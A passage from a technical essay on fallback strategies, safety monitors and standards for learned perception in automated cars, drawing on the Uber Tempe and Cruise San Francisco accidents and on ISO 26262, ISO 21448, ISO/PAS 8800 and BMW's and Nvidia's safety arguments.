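- Pulling over means steering across a road that the car may be perceiving wrongly.
- Handing control to a person takes time, and the person may not be paying attention.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, notes that an immediate stop can also be hazardous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

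The ideal fallback would be a simple controller that needs no learned perception, as in the Simplex architecture. Ferreira and colleagues consider this hard to design for many systems that rely on cameras, because the controller still has to know what is around it. Developers therefore usually fall back on a human driver or an emergency brake. Handing over to a driver can be hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction, and emergency braking can be unsafe on a motorway.

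### A time budget at 50 km/h

Gao, Gautam and colleagues point out in *Physical AI* (2026) that how fast a machine must respond depends on the physical process it controls. For a car approaching a pedestrian, it depends on speed and distance. At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres per second. The table breaks down the distance travelled, using invented but plausible times and a camera that takes ten images per second.

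| Step | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The network processes the first image of the pedestrian | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Four more images confirm the detection | 0.4 s | 5.6 m |
| The brakes build up pressure | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| The car brakes at 7 m/s² until it stops | 2.0 s | 13.8 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | about 25 m |

If the pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, a car that brakes after the first image stops 0.7 metres short of the pedestrian, but one that waits for all five images hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h.

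Designers make the system wait for confirmation because detectors also report obstacles that don't exist. Suppose a false detection starts once in every 10,000 images. At 10 images per second, that is 360 times in 100 hours of driving. The benefit of a longer wait depends on how long the false detections last.

| Images required | Impact speed at 20 m | False braking per 100 hours, independent errors | False braking per 100 hours, persistent errors |
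|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no impact | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 11 km/h | 0.04 | 288 |
| 3 | 20 km/h | practically 0 | 230 |
| 4 | 25 km/h | practically 0 | 184 |
| 5 | 30 km/h | practically 0 | 147 |

The third column assumes that errors in successive images are independent, in which case waiting for a second image removes almost all false braking. The last column assumes that each false detection has an 80 percent chance of lasting for another image. This is more realistic for something like a misleading shadow, because images taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same. Waiting does little about such persistent errors: the car still brakes for nothing 147 times in 100 hours, even after using up the whole safety margin.

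False braking is dangerous too. Suppose a second car is following one second behind at the same speed when the first brakes at 7 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at about 35 km/h. That is faster than the pedestrian impact in the last row, although seat belts and bodywork protect the people in the cars.

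According to the NTSB, Uber's self-driving test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal crash described below. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show how many of the test cars had braked needlessly, so it is only weak evidence about the risk of false braking. But it helps explain why a developer might want to suppress doubtful alarms.

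### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with a human operator in the driver's seat. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and its radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, at a distance of about 107 metres. The NTSB reconstructed what the system made of her after that:

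| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
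| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the classification changed, the system ignored the object's earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that the woman was walking steadily across the road. The designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk unless the system continuously classified them as pedestrians. They could have listed this hazard in advance, because the fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed like this.

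When the system finally detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it did not brake. Uber had defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In these situations, which left the least time to react, the system suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber told the investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms.

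During that second, the car covered about 19 of the remaining 22 metres. Police tests showed that it could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road. If the brakes had taken full effect 0.2 seconds after the system recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 23 km/h instead of 63.

Removing the delay alone would not have achieved this, because Uber also limited the braking itself. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², longer than the time left. After the delay, if the permitted braking could not prevent a collision, the system would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, but would not brake hard just to make the crash less severe. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact.

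Uber relied on the operator to act in such cases, but the system didn't warn her when it began to suppress braking. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start responding. It also cites research showing that people become worse at monitoring an automated system when it rarely fails, so improving the driving system can make the operator a less reliable fallback.

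Uber's fallback relied on two assumptions that failed in Tempe: that the car could safely wait a second to rule out a false alarm, and that the operator would intervene during that second.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It was inactive because Uber had set it to switch off whenever the automated driving system was on. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, since their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

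Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. However, in a British research centre's track test, the car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably.

In the simulation, Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before the impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Uber's system detected the emergency only at 1.2 seconds and then suppressed braking for another second. Volvo's system also waited about a second between warning and braking, but it detected the danger early enough to have time for that delay.

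Uber later changed the driving system so that it kept an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, accounted for people crossing the road anywhere, and could brake to reduce the severity of a crash. Uber also phased out the one-second delay, moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second operator back in each car.

### San Francisco, October 2023

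In the second accident, a driverless taxi did react after a crash, but its reaction caused further harm. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. An external review that Cruise (2024) published includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which gives this sequence:

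1. The Nissan hit the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. The taxi was tracking both, but its software didn't consider that they might collide with each other.
2. The pedestrian landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. This was also the last moment at which a braking command could have prevented the impact.
3. The taxi began to brake and steer away 0.25 seconds before the impact, and hit her at 30 km/h.
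4. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors used for collision detection had only her raised leg in view. The software had lost track of her position and classified the crash as a side impact.
5. For a side impact, the software chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then moved off, reaching 12 km/h.
6. One rear wheel was turning differently from the other wheels. The software treated this as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact and ordered an immediate stop. The taxi came to rest three seconds later.

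Exponent doubts that a human driver could have avoided the first impact, but says that an attentive one would have noticed it and checked before driving on. The manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian was a safety measure, meant to take the car out of traffic after a crash. It depended on the software correctly identifying where the car had hit something and whether the car needed to move, and the software got both wrong. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

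The software chose its fallback using the same tracking that had just lost the pedestrian. Her legs stayed visible to a left-side camera throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A conventional check that compares wheel speeds, and needs no information about pedestrians, stopped the taxi several seconds too late. The check's designers probably never considered the reason it worked here.

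Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident, so looking only for such faults would have missed the problem. Koopman (2024) points out that both the main report and Exponent's analysis leave safety engineering and operational safety practices out of scope.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) says that the same wrong response could follow other collisions with a pedestrian lying low in the car's path. Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury would recur once every 16 to 160 million kilometres. Its fleet had driven more than 8 million kilometres. The chance of at least one such collision in 8 million kilometres is about 39 percent at the higher rate and about 5 percent at the lower. The accident is therefore consistent with the estimate, though it fits the higher rate better.

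Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed its collision detection so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. In its recall notice, NHTSA (2023) warned that moving after a crash can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. The agency was also investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It had received two crash reports, and its staff had found two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

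California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the pull-over manoeuvre at its first meeting with the department. The external review found that Cruise had played or tried to play the full video, but that the connections may have hidden the dragging and Cruise had not mentioned the dragging aloud. It found no evidence that Cruise intended to deceive. Even so, regulators and other developers can learn from a failed fallback only if the operator explains what happened after the first impact.

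### Responding in stages

A car can respond to an alarm by braking gently at first, rather than ignoring it or braking as hard as possible. In the 20-metre example, it could brake at 3 m/s² as soon as the first image shows a pedestrian, then brake fully once four more images confirm the detection. It would then hit the pedestrian at about 21 km/h instead of 30, with less than half the energy. If the alarm turned out to be false, the car would have slowed by only about 4 km/h, and a driver behind would have much more time to react.

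Some alarms don't require the car to slow down. Ferreira and colleagues describe ways to repair or replace the doubtful output, such as removing haze from an image or switching to a backup sensor. If a network can't tell a car from a truck, the system could treat the object as a vehicle. These methods work only when the system can identify what is wrong. Removing haze won't help if the network misses a pedestrian in a clear image.

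Cruise also had graded responses to malfunctions, with five levels:

- **Minor fault:** the car keeps working until the end of its shift.
- **Tolerable fault in a safety system:** it finishes its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and returns for repair.
- **Reduced driving performance:** it pulls over to a safe place.
- **Partial loss of the main driving system:** a secondary system slows the car and steers it away from high-risk places such as intersections.
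- **Total loss of the main driving system:** the car stops quickly in its lane.

A scheme like this avoids unnecessary emergency stops, but the car has to diagnose its condition correctly. A network that overlooks a person is not malfunctioning in this sense, so the car would continue normally. The middle levels also require the car to find a safe place and steer there, which is hard if the fault affects perception.

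### A second channel or a remote human

A second driving channel could take over when the first becomes unreliable and, instead of making an emergency stop, keep driving until the car reached a safe place. But it would have to perceive the road well enough to do so. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant components may share software, communication, calibration or power supplies. Two channels that used Cruise's map would both have had the mislabelled lane edge.

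Uber's experience with Volvo's emergency brake shows that even two separate systems need careful integration. If one commands hard braking and the other commands steering around an obstacle, the car needs a way to choose between them. Giving priority to the braking command is simple and would have helped in Tempe, but the car would then also brake for every false alarm from that system. A monitor with as many false alarms as the combination in the runway experiment, which rejected almost two-fifths of the images that the network got right, couldn't have direct control of the brakes.

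Remote assistants can help once a car has stopped, but they are usually too slow to prevent a collision less than a second away. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the car wait for remote confirmation before moving again. This seems right, because a camera image showed the pedestrian's legs. According to notes from a later internal review, one remote assistant heard the bumps and another saw the car already pulling over, but the external investigators could not verify these accounts. If the accounts are accurate, the assistants noticed something was wrong but had no chance to stop the car.

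Such a rule would also leave cars standing in traffic after harmless bumps, perhaps for minutes if the connection fails. The remote assistant sees the scene through the car's sensors and can misjudge it, as happened in Waymo's school bus incident in Austin.

A car can gain time without any of these aids by driving more slowly before an alarm. At 30 km/h, the car in the time budget could wait for all five images and still stop within about 12 metres, less than half the distance it needs at 50 km/h. It could therefore filter out brief errors without hitting the pedestrian 20 metres ahead. Driving at 30 km/h may add only a little time to a trip on city streets, but it is hazardous on a motorway.

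## What do current standards and production cars rely on?

For learned components, current standards rely mainly on a safety argument that the developer builds for each project and supports with tests and field data. In cars with driver assistance, a simple monitor often has to stop only the errors that an attentive driver couldn't correct. Cars that let the driver look away need far more from their perception systems, and the standards largely leave developers to work out how much more.

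### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 assumes that the specification is safe and covers only deviations from it. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) illustrates this with potholes. If the specification doesn't require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, hitting a pothole at full speed is not a malfunction, and engineers derive no safety requirement from it. The paper, from BMW and three partners, describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets the driver look away from the road.

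Werling and colleagues consider another limitation more serious. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they identify. Suppose a car has to detect pedestrians within 50 metres and locate them to within 1 metre. Thorough testing will always turn up cases that violate this requirement. Developers can make such cases rarer, but they can't be certain the car will meet the requirement in every new combination of conditions.

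ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind and calls their causes functional insufficiencies. The specification of the whole vehicle may be insufficient, as with the potholes. An electronic part may also be insufficiently specified or perform too poorly, as when a working detector misses a pedestrian.

Developers sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. The examples here are invented:

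| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian in plain view on a dry day | An odd-looking lorry that the detector happens to recognise |
| Hazardous | Low sun shining into the camera | A person behind a sheet of cardboard, before anyone has recorded a miss |

The standard has separate chapters for known and unknown scenarios. For known scenarios, ISO lists verification of sensing, planning, actuation and the integrated system, and then evaluation of the remaining risk. Nobody can write a test for an unknown scenario, so developers have to search for such scenarios and estimate how often new ones still appear.

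This also affects what engineers can show about a monitor. They can test any monitor in a known scenario like low sun, but for unknown scenarios they need one that works without recognising the scenario, such as a monitor that measures the distance to any obstacle.

Unlike ISO 26262, ISO 21448 ignores exposure in its first screening, so a hazard can't be dropped because it arises only in rare situations. Under ISO 26262, the hands-free motorway feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed was rated QM, but it would have been ASIL B with the highest exposure.

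Frequency matters later, when developers compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion. One criterion is that the car must be at least as safe as the system it replaces. Another is a positive risk balance, meaning the safety benefits outweigh any new risks. Developers then use the criterion to set targets for simulations, track tests and road tests.

### A steering limiter and an attentive driver

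Many systems on the road are at Level 2 of the SAE driving automation scale, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. Werling and colleagues use a lane-keeping system to explain why simple monitors work well at this level.

If the system suddenly steers hard out of the lane, the driver can't correct it even with both hands on the wheel. This hazard requires an ASIL D mechanism, but it can be a simple limit on steering force and speed, with no camera or lane detection. Like the torque limit in E-Gas, it works regardless of what is wrong with the function it guards.

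The limiter doesn't stop the car from drifting gently out of its lane. A driver can usually correct this, so developers typically rate the remaining hazard QM under ISO 26262. Under ISO 21448, they might then accept one lane-keeping failure per 1,000 hours. About 3,000 hours without a failure would demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, and 20 test cars driving eight hours a day could drive those hours in under three weeks.

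The learned component can therefore be mediocre, because a limiter stops its severe errors and a person corrects the mild ones. But this works only if the person is paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not.

At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over when the car requests it. A gentle drift out of the lane then becomes dangerous, because nobody is watching for it. Tightening the limiter wouldn't help, since the same gentle steering is correct in a bend. Only something that perceives the lane can tell the two apart. Werling and colleagues conclude that the division of labour no longer works at this level and that every component involved in detecting danger is highly safety-critical.

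### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before a full international standard is ready. It concentrates on machine learning but doesn't detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

The specification applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI used as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own safety argument, just as the detector it guards does. Conventional parts can stay under ISO 26262. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), which applies the specification to a learned estimate of a battery's charge, recommends first determining where ISO 26262 still applies.

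ISO proposes a causal model for tracing an AI system's functional insufficiencies to their sources. It includes a cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause and a classification of errors by their effect on safety. Applied to the pedestrian with the cardboard, the chain might look like this:

1. **Root cause:** the training images contain hardly anyone carrying a large object.
2. **Output insufficiency:** the detector gives the person a score of 0.03 and draws no box.
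3. **Hazard:** the car keeps driving towards the person.

This resembles the older chain from fault to error to failure, except that nothing is broken. Developers use the model to derive safety requirements and ways to reduce risk. They could collect more images to address the root cause, or add a monitor to keep the missing box from leading to a hazard. The monitor's designers wouldn't need to know about the gap in the training images, but they would need another way to detect the person.

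An annex gives examples of technical measures. In ISO's August 2024 draft, these include architectural redundancy, handling of OOD inputs and changes in the data over time, and monitoring of the environment during operation. The draft also lists confidence calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence scores so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.9 are right about 90 percent of the time. The annex is informative rather than mandatory, so a developer can choose among the measures.

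ISO says it doesn't set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because AI has too many uses in cars and the technology changes too quickly. The specification therefore concentrates on how to build an assurance argument, or safety case, for each project.

The argument combines numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. In the draft's example, developers can justify its assumptions, its inferences and its evidence separately. For a lidar monitor that brakes for obstacles, an assessor might question any of the following:

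- The developer assumes that the car will never drive in fog thick enough to blind the lidar.
- The developer infers that a car that brakes for every upright obstacle will also avoid pedestrians, including one lying on the road.
- The evidence comes from test scenes that may be easier than the roads where customers drive.

The argument could fail on all three points even if the monitor's program had no faults.

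The argument also has to stay valid after the car goes on sale. ISO includes regular re-evaluation, field data collection, and steps for retraining and re-approving the AI system. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to operation. That approval could catch a drop in a monitor's coverage like the one in the CARLA experiment, if the developer tests the monitor and the AI system together.

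### How a threshold can look precise

Abbaspour and colleagues give examples of such requirements for their hands-free feature. The learned module that checks the road combines satellite positioning, camera and radar, and calculates a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score falls below 0.80, the car must alert the driver and begin to slow within 100 milliseconds.

The original analysis under ISO 26262 required no safe state, so the new requirement is a clear improvement. But the numbers are the researchers' own illustrations and would need more work before anyone could use them.

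One requirement allows the module to be wrong in at most 1 percent of its classifications, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, the module makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the first limit allows 1,800 errors. If engineers count a continuous error as one false classification, the module could be wrong for six minutes in a row and still meet both limits. A car at 100 km/h would travel 10 kilometres in that time. If they count each wrong classification separately, the second limit is 1,800 times stricter than the first.

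The researchers also give an example target of no more than one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so the target is met only if at most one false classification in 1,000 leads to an undesired event. The driver, the other requirements or luck would have to keep the rest from doing so.

If tests show that the risk is too high, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest tightening the requirements, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85. This catches errors with confidence scores between those values. If the module wrongly places the car on the motorway with a confidence of 0.95, neither threshold catches the error.

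A further requirement creates a new hazard. If the car's estimated position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds, the car has to alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less until the calibration is restored. Slowing that much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, the same risk that makes false alarms dangerous. The example shows that engineers can write testable requirements for a monitor, but that such requirements can still be wrong.

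### Guidance on monitors from outside the car industry

The most detailed official guidance on monitors for AI applies to industry in general. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment. According to TR 5469, some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

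TR 5469 classifies AI partly by its role. AI that makes decisions within a safety-related system is at usage level A1, and AI that only does diagnosis in such a system is at A2. At level D, the AI is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function. A developer who wants to rely entirely on a conventional monitor for safety has to achieve something like level D, although the monitor may still need a source of information about the road.

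The report describes three basic designs, which a developer can combine. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

- A monitor detects a problem and switches to a conventional backup, or simply turns the power off.
- A supervisor keeps the AI's actions within safe limits, as in a safety cage.
- Several AI components do the same job, and the system votes on or combines their outputs.

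In the first design, the monitor can be conventional or learned. If it is learned, the developer has to consider how independent it is of the component it guards. As in Simplex, the system must switch to the backup while the backup can still recover.

The report warns that a supervisor can be too strict. If its limits are very tight, the AI behaves just like the supervisor, and there is no point in using the AI. In a car, a supervisor that always required enough distance to cover the worst imaginable sensor error might never allow a network to drive at normal speed.

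Simple limits on inputs, by contrast, are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data, particularly when each input consists of many values. The frosted-glass images in the runway experiment are an example.

Anyone developing a monitor is advised to consider four points:

- which types of AI fault it detects
- how these faults show up while the system runs
- how different monitors compare in performance tests
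- which interventions can deal with a fault and the hazards that follow

These points would make a good checklist for a design review, and the runway study addresses at least the first three. But they don't set a minimum level of performance, so a developer could consider all four and still choose a monitor that catches half of the errors.

TR 5469 also keeps the fault model. Engineers break the AI system into elements, including its datasets and its learning process, and identify how each could fail. Applying the model to every element makes the analysis complete at the chosen level of abstraction. The model can include an entry such as "training data lack important cases", which covers the pedestrian with the cardboard but, like "indeterminate output" in the A330 analysis, is too vague to suggest a test.

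Statistics only partly close this gap. According to the report, testing can give a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper bound, and the interval is valid only if the test data are similar enough to what the system encounters in use.

### Where the revisions stand

ISO is revising all three standards for cars. None of the new editions was finished in early December 2026.

The third edition of ISO 26262 has moved from working drafts to a formal vote. In mid-2026, Part 7 and Part 9, which covers ASIL decomposition, were still working drafts. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on drafts of several parts, including Part 5 (hardware), Part 8 (supporting processes) and Part 10 (guidelines). The ballot runs until early January 2027.

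These drafts still exclude nominal performance, so missed detections will still be left to the other standards unless ISO changes the scope before publication.

ISO registered a second edition of ISO 21448 as a project in October 2025, and according to the project page, a working group has prepared a draft.

In February 2026, ISO marked the current specification, ISO 8800, for revision. Its record shows that ISO abandoned an earlier plan for a two-part specification. Instead, on 7 October 2026, ISO registered the first two parts of a full international standard. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Part 2* will set general requirements and describe the AI safety life cycle. Later parts can add detail for particular applications and methods, such as machine learning.

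TR 5469 is also getting a successor, the three-part ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part will contain requirements, including some for conventional safety functions that guard a system using AI. The second will give guidance and the third examples. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation, still lists all three as approved projects without a published draft. Developers are supposed to use the series together with the functional safety standards for their industry, so it could fill a gap in ISO 26262 without a change to that standard's scope.

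### BMW's Level 3 system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 takes over only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h. These restrictions are a safety measure. With braking of 7 m/s², a car stops from 60 km/h in about 20 metres, compared with 93 metres from 130 km/h. At the lower speed, the system has more time to confirm a detection and can respond to closer obstacles.

Werling and colleagues' framework starts with a list of hazard scenarios and a redundant design, and doesn't rely on a single monitor to make the system safe. Engineers measure how uncertain each part is, simulate many situations in which these uncertainties combine, and compare the resulting risk with an acceptance criterion. If the risk is too high, a sensitivity analysis shows which uncertainties contribute most. Monitoring continues after the car is on the road.

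Redundancy reduces the amount of testing needed because the system can tolerate an error in one sensor. In a simplified example, a car with a camera, a lidar and a radar brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. The car still responds correctly if only one sensor misses a pedestrian or detects one that isn't there.

Suppose that in 1,000 representative encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The researchers estimate each sensor's failure probability as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2), which gives p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002 and p₃ = 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

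P(car fails to brake) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

The estimated failure rate is about one in 91,000 encounters. To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, engineers would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, or 100 times as many. Both figures are average estimates. Demonstrating the rate with 95 percent confidence would take about three times as many whole-system encounters.

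The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray makes both the camera and the lidar miss the pedestrian. The failure rate then rises from 0.000011 to about 0.00011, ten times the estimate. A test with 1,000 encounters would have a 90 percent chance of including no such case.

Werling and colleagues call the assumption of independence a first analysis, and their framework has a separate step for examining dependence. They also warn that they chose their examples for clarity and that the numbers may be unrealistic. The paper is therefore good evidence of how BMW argued for the system's safety, but not of how often the real sensors fail together.

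The framework distinguishes learned parts from conventional ones only where necessary. A neural network and a radar filter can each miss a pedestrian, and engineers can measure how often each does. Learned parts need extra care, partly because a network may do better on its training data than on new images. The framework relies much less than E-Gas does on a simple monitor that engineers can verify completely, and it does not require them to decide in advance which channel to trust.

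### Nvidia's learned driver and its checks

Nvidia's software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA instead pairs an end-to-end learned driving system with a classical safety stack. An end-to-end system uses learned models from sensor data to planned path, so it may not produce a list of detected objects for a plausibility check to examine. A separate stack can still check the path itself, for example against the distance to obstacles.

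NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the same pairing in the company's wider safety system, Halos, which combines the Alpamayo driving model with "independent safety checks". Halos also protects against more conventional problems through a redundant architecture in the Hyperion vehicle platform, hardware protections in the car's computer, and software safeguards in the operating system.

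On paper, this is close to the Simplex architecture. How much protection it gives depends on how the parts work together, and Nvidia's overview doesn't go into these details:

- **Arbitration.** The car needs a rule for conflicting commands, which Uber's test cars lacked.
- **Shared inputs.** The two sides may use the same cameras, and the safety stack may get its obstacles from a neural network.
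- **Performance.** A reader would need to know what share of the learned driver's dangerous errors the checks stop, and how often they intervene without need.

The choice of arbitration also affects how complex the classical side has to be. It can be fairly simple if it only limits the learned driver's commands, but not if it has to drive the car to a safe place.

Nvidia cites outside evidence, including certification of its development processes by the testing company TÜV SÜD and other assessments of elements of Halos. Nvidia also offers simulation tests and runs a laboratory that inspects how partners integrate these elements. Such assessments can show that engineers worked carefully and that a part meets its requirements, but they don't measure how many of the learned driver's mistakes the safety checks would catch in a particular car.

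BMW and Nvidia thus publicly support different parts of a safety argument. BMW explains how to calculate the whole car's risk from sensor failures, using illustrative numbers. Nvidia names the layers of protection and who has assessed them. Neither publishes the measured rate at which its main system and its safeguards fail together, the figure that matters most for judging a monitor.

### Evidence or judgement?

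Supporters of the current approach can argue that a fixed coverage requirement for monitors would be worse. ISO 26262 can demand 99 percent coverage of hardware failures because engineers have failure rates for the hardware. A monitor's coverage of a learned component depends on which mistakes the component makes, as in the CARLA experiment. A certificate for the monitor alone could therefore be misleading, but a safety argument covering the monitor and component together could be accurate if it is renewed after each change.

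An argument can also consider the whole car. A monitor that catches half of a detector's errors may be enough if a driver supervises and the car is moving slowly, but it would be far too weak for a driverless taxi on a motorway. Other standards take a similar approach. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) notes that the American standard UL 4600 explicitly names problems of neural networks and requires developers to justify their safety claims rigorously.

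Critics can reply that rigour is hard to judge without a benchmark. Werling and colleagues argue that existing standards alone don't provide the means to validate a Level 3 system. ISO 21448 suggests breaking down an acceptable risk for the whole car into performance targets for its components, but is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that this breakdown has already given the AI component its targets.

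A developer could therefore follow both documents and still have no agreed way to calculate how good the pedestrian detector and its monitor need to be. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* describes ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that the standards together don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

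The standards specify what developers should analyse, what they should document and when they should look again, which is an improvement over treating a missed pedestrian as outside the scope. But the critics have the stronger case on whether a given monitor is good enough, because two competent assessors could examine the same monitor and test results and disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

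The new ISO 8800 could narrow that disagreement, because its second part will contain requirements. But these will apply to every kind of AI and every use in a car, so any figure for how many missed pedestrians a monitor must catch would probably have to come in a later part.
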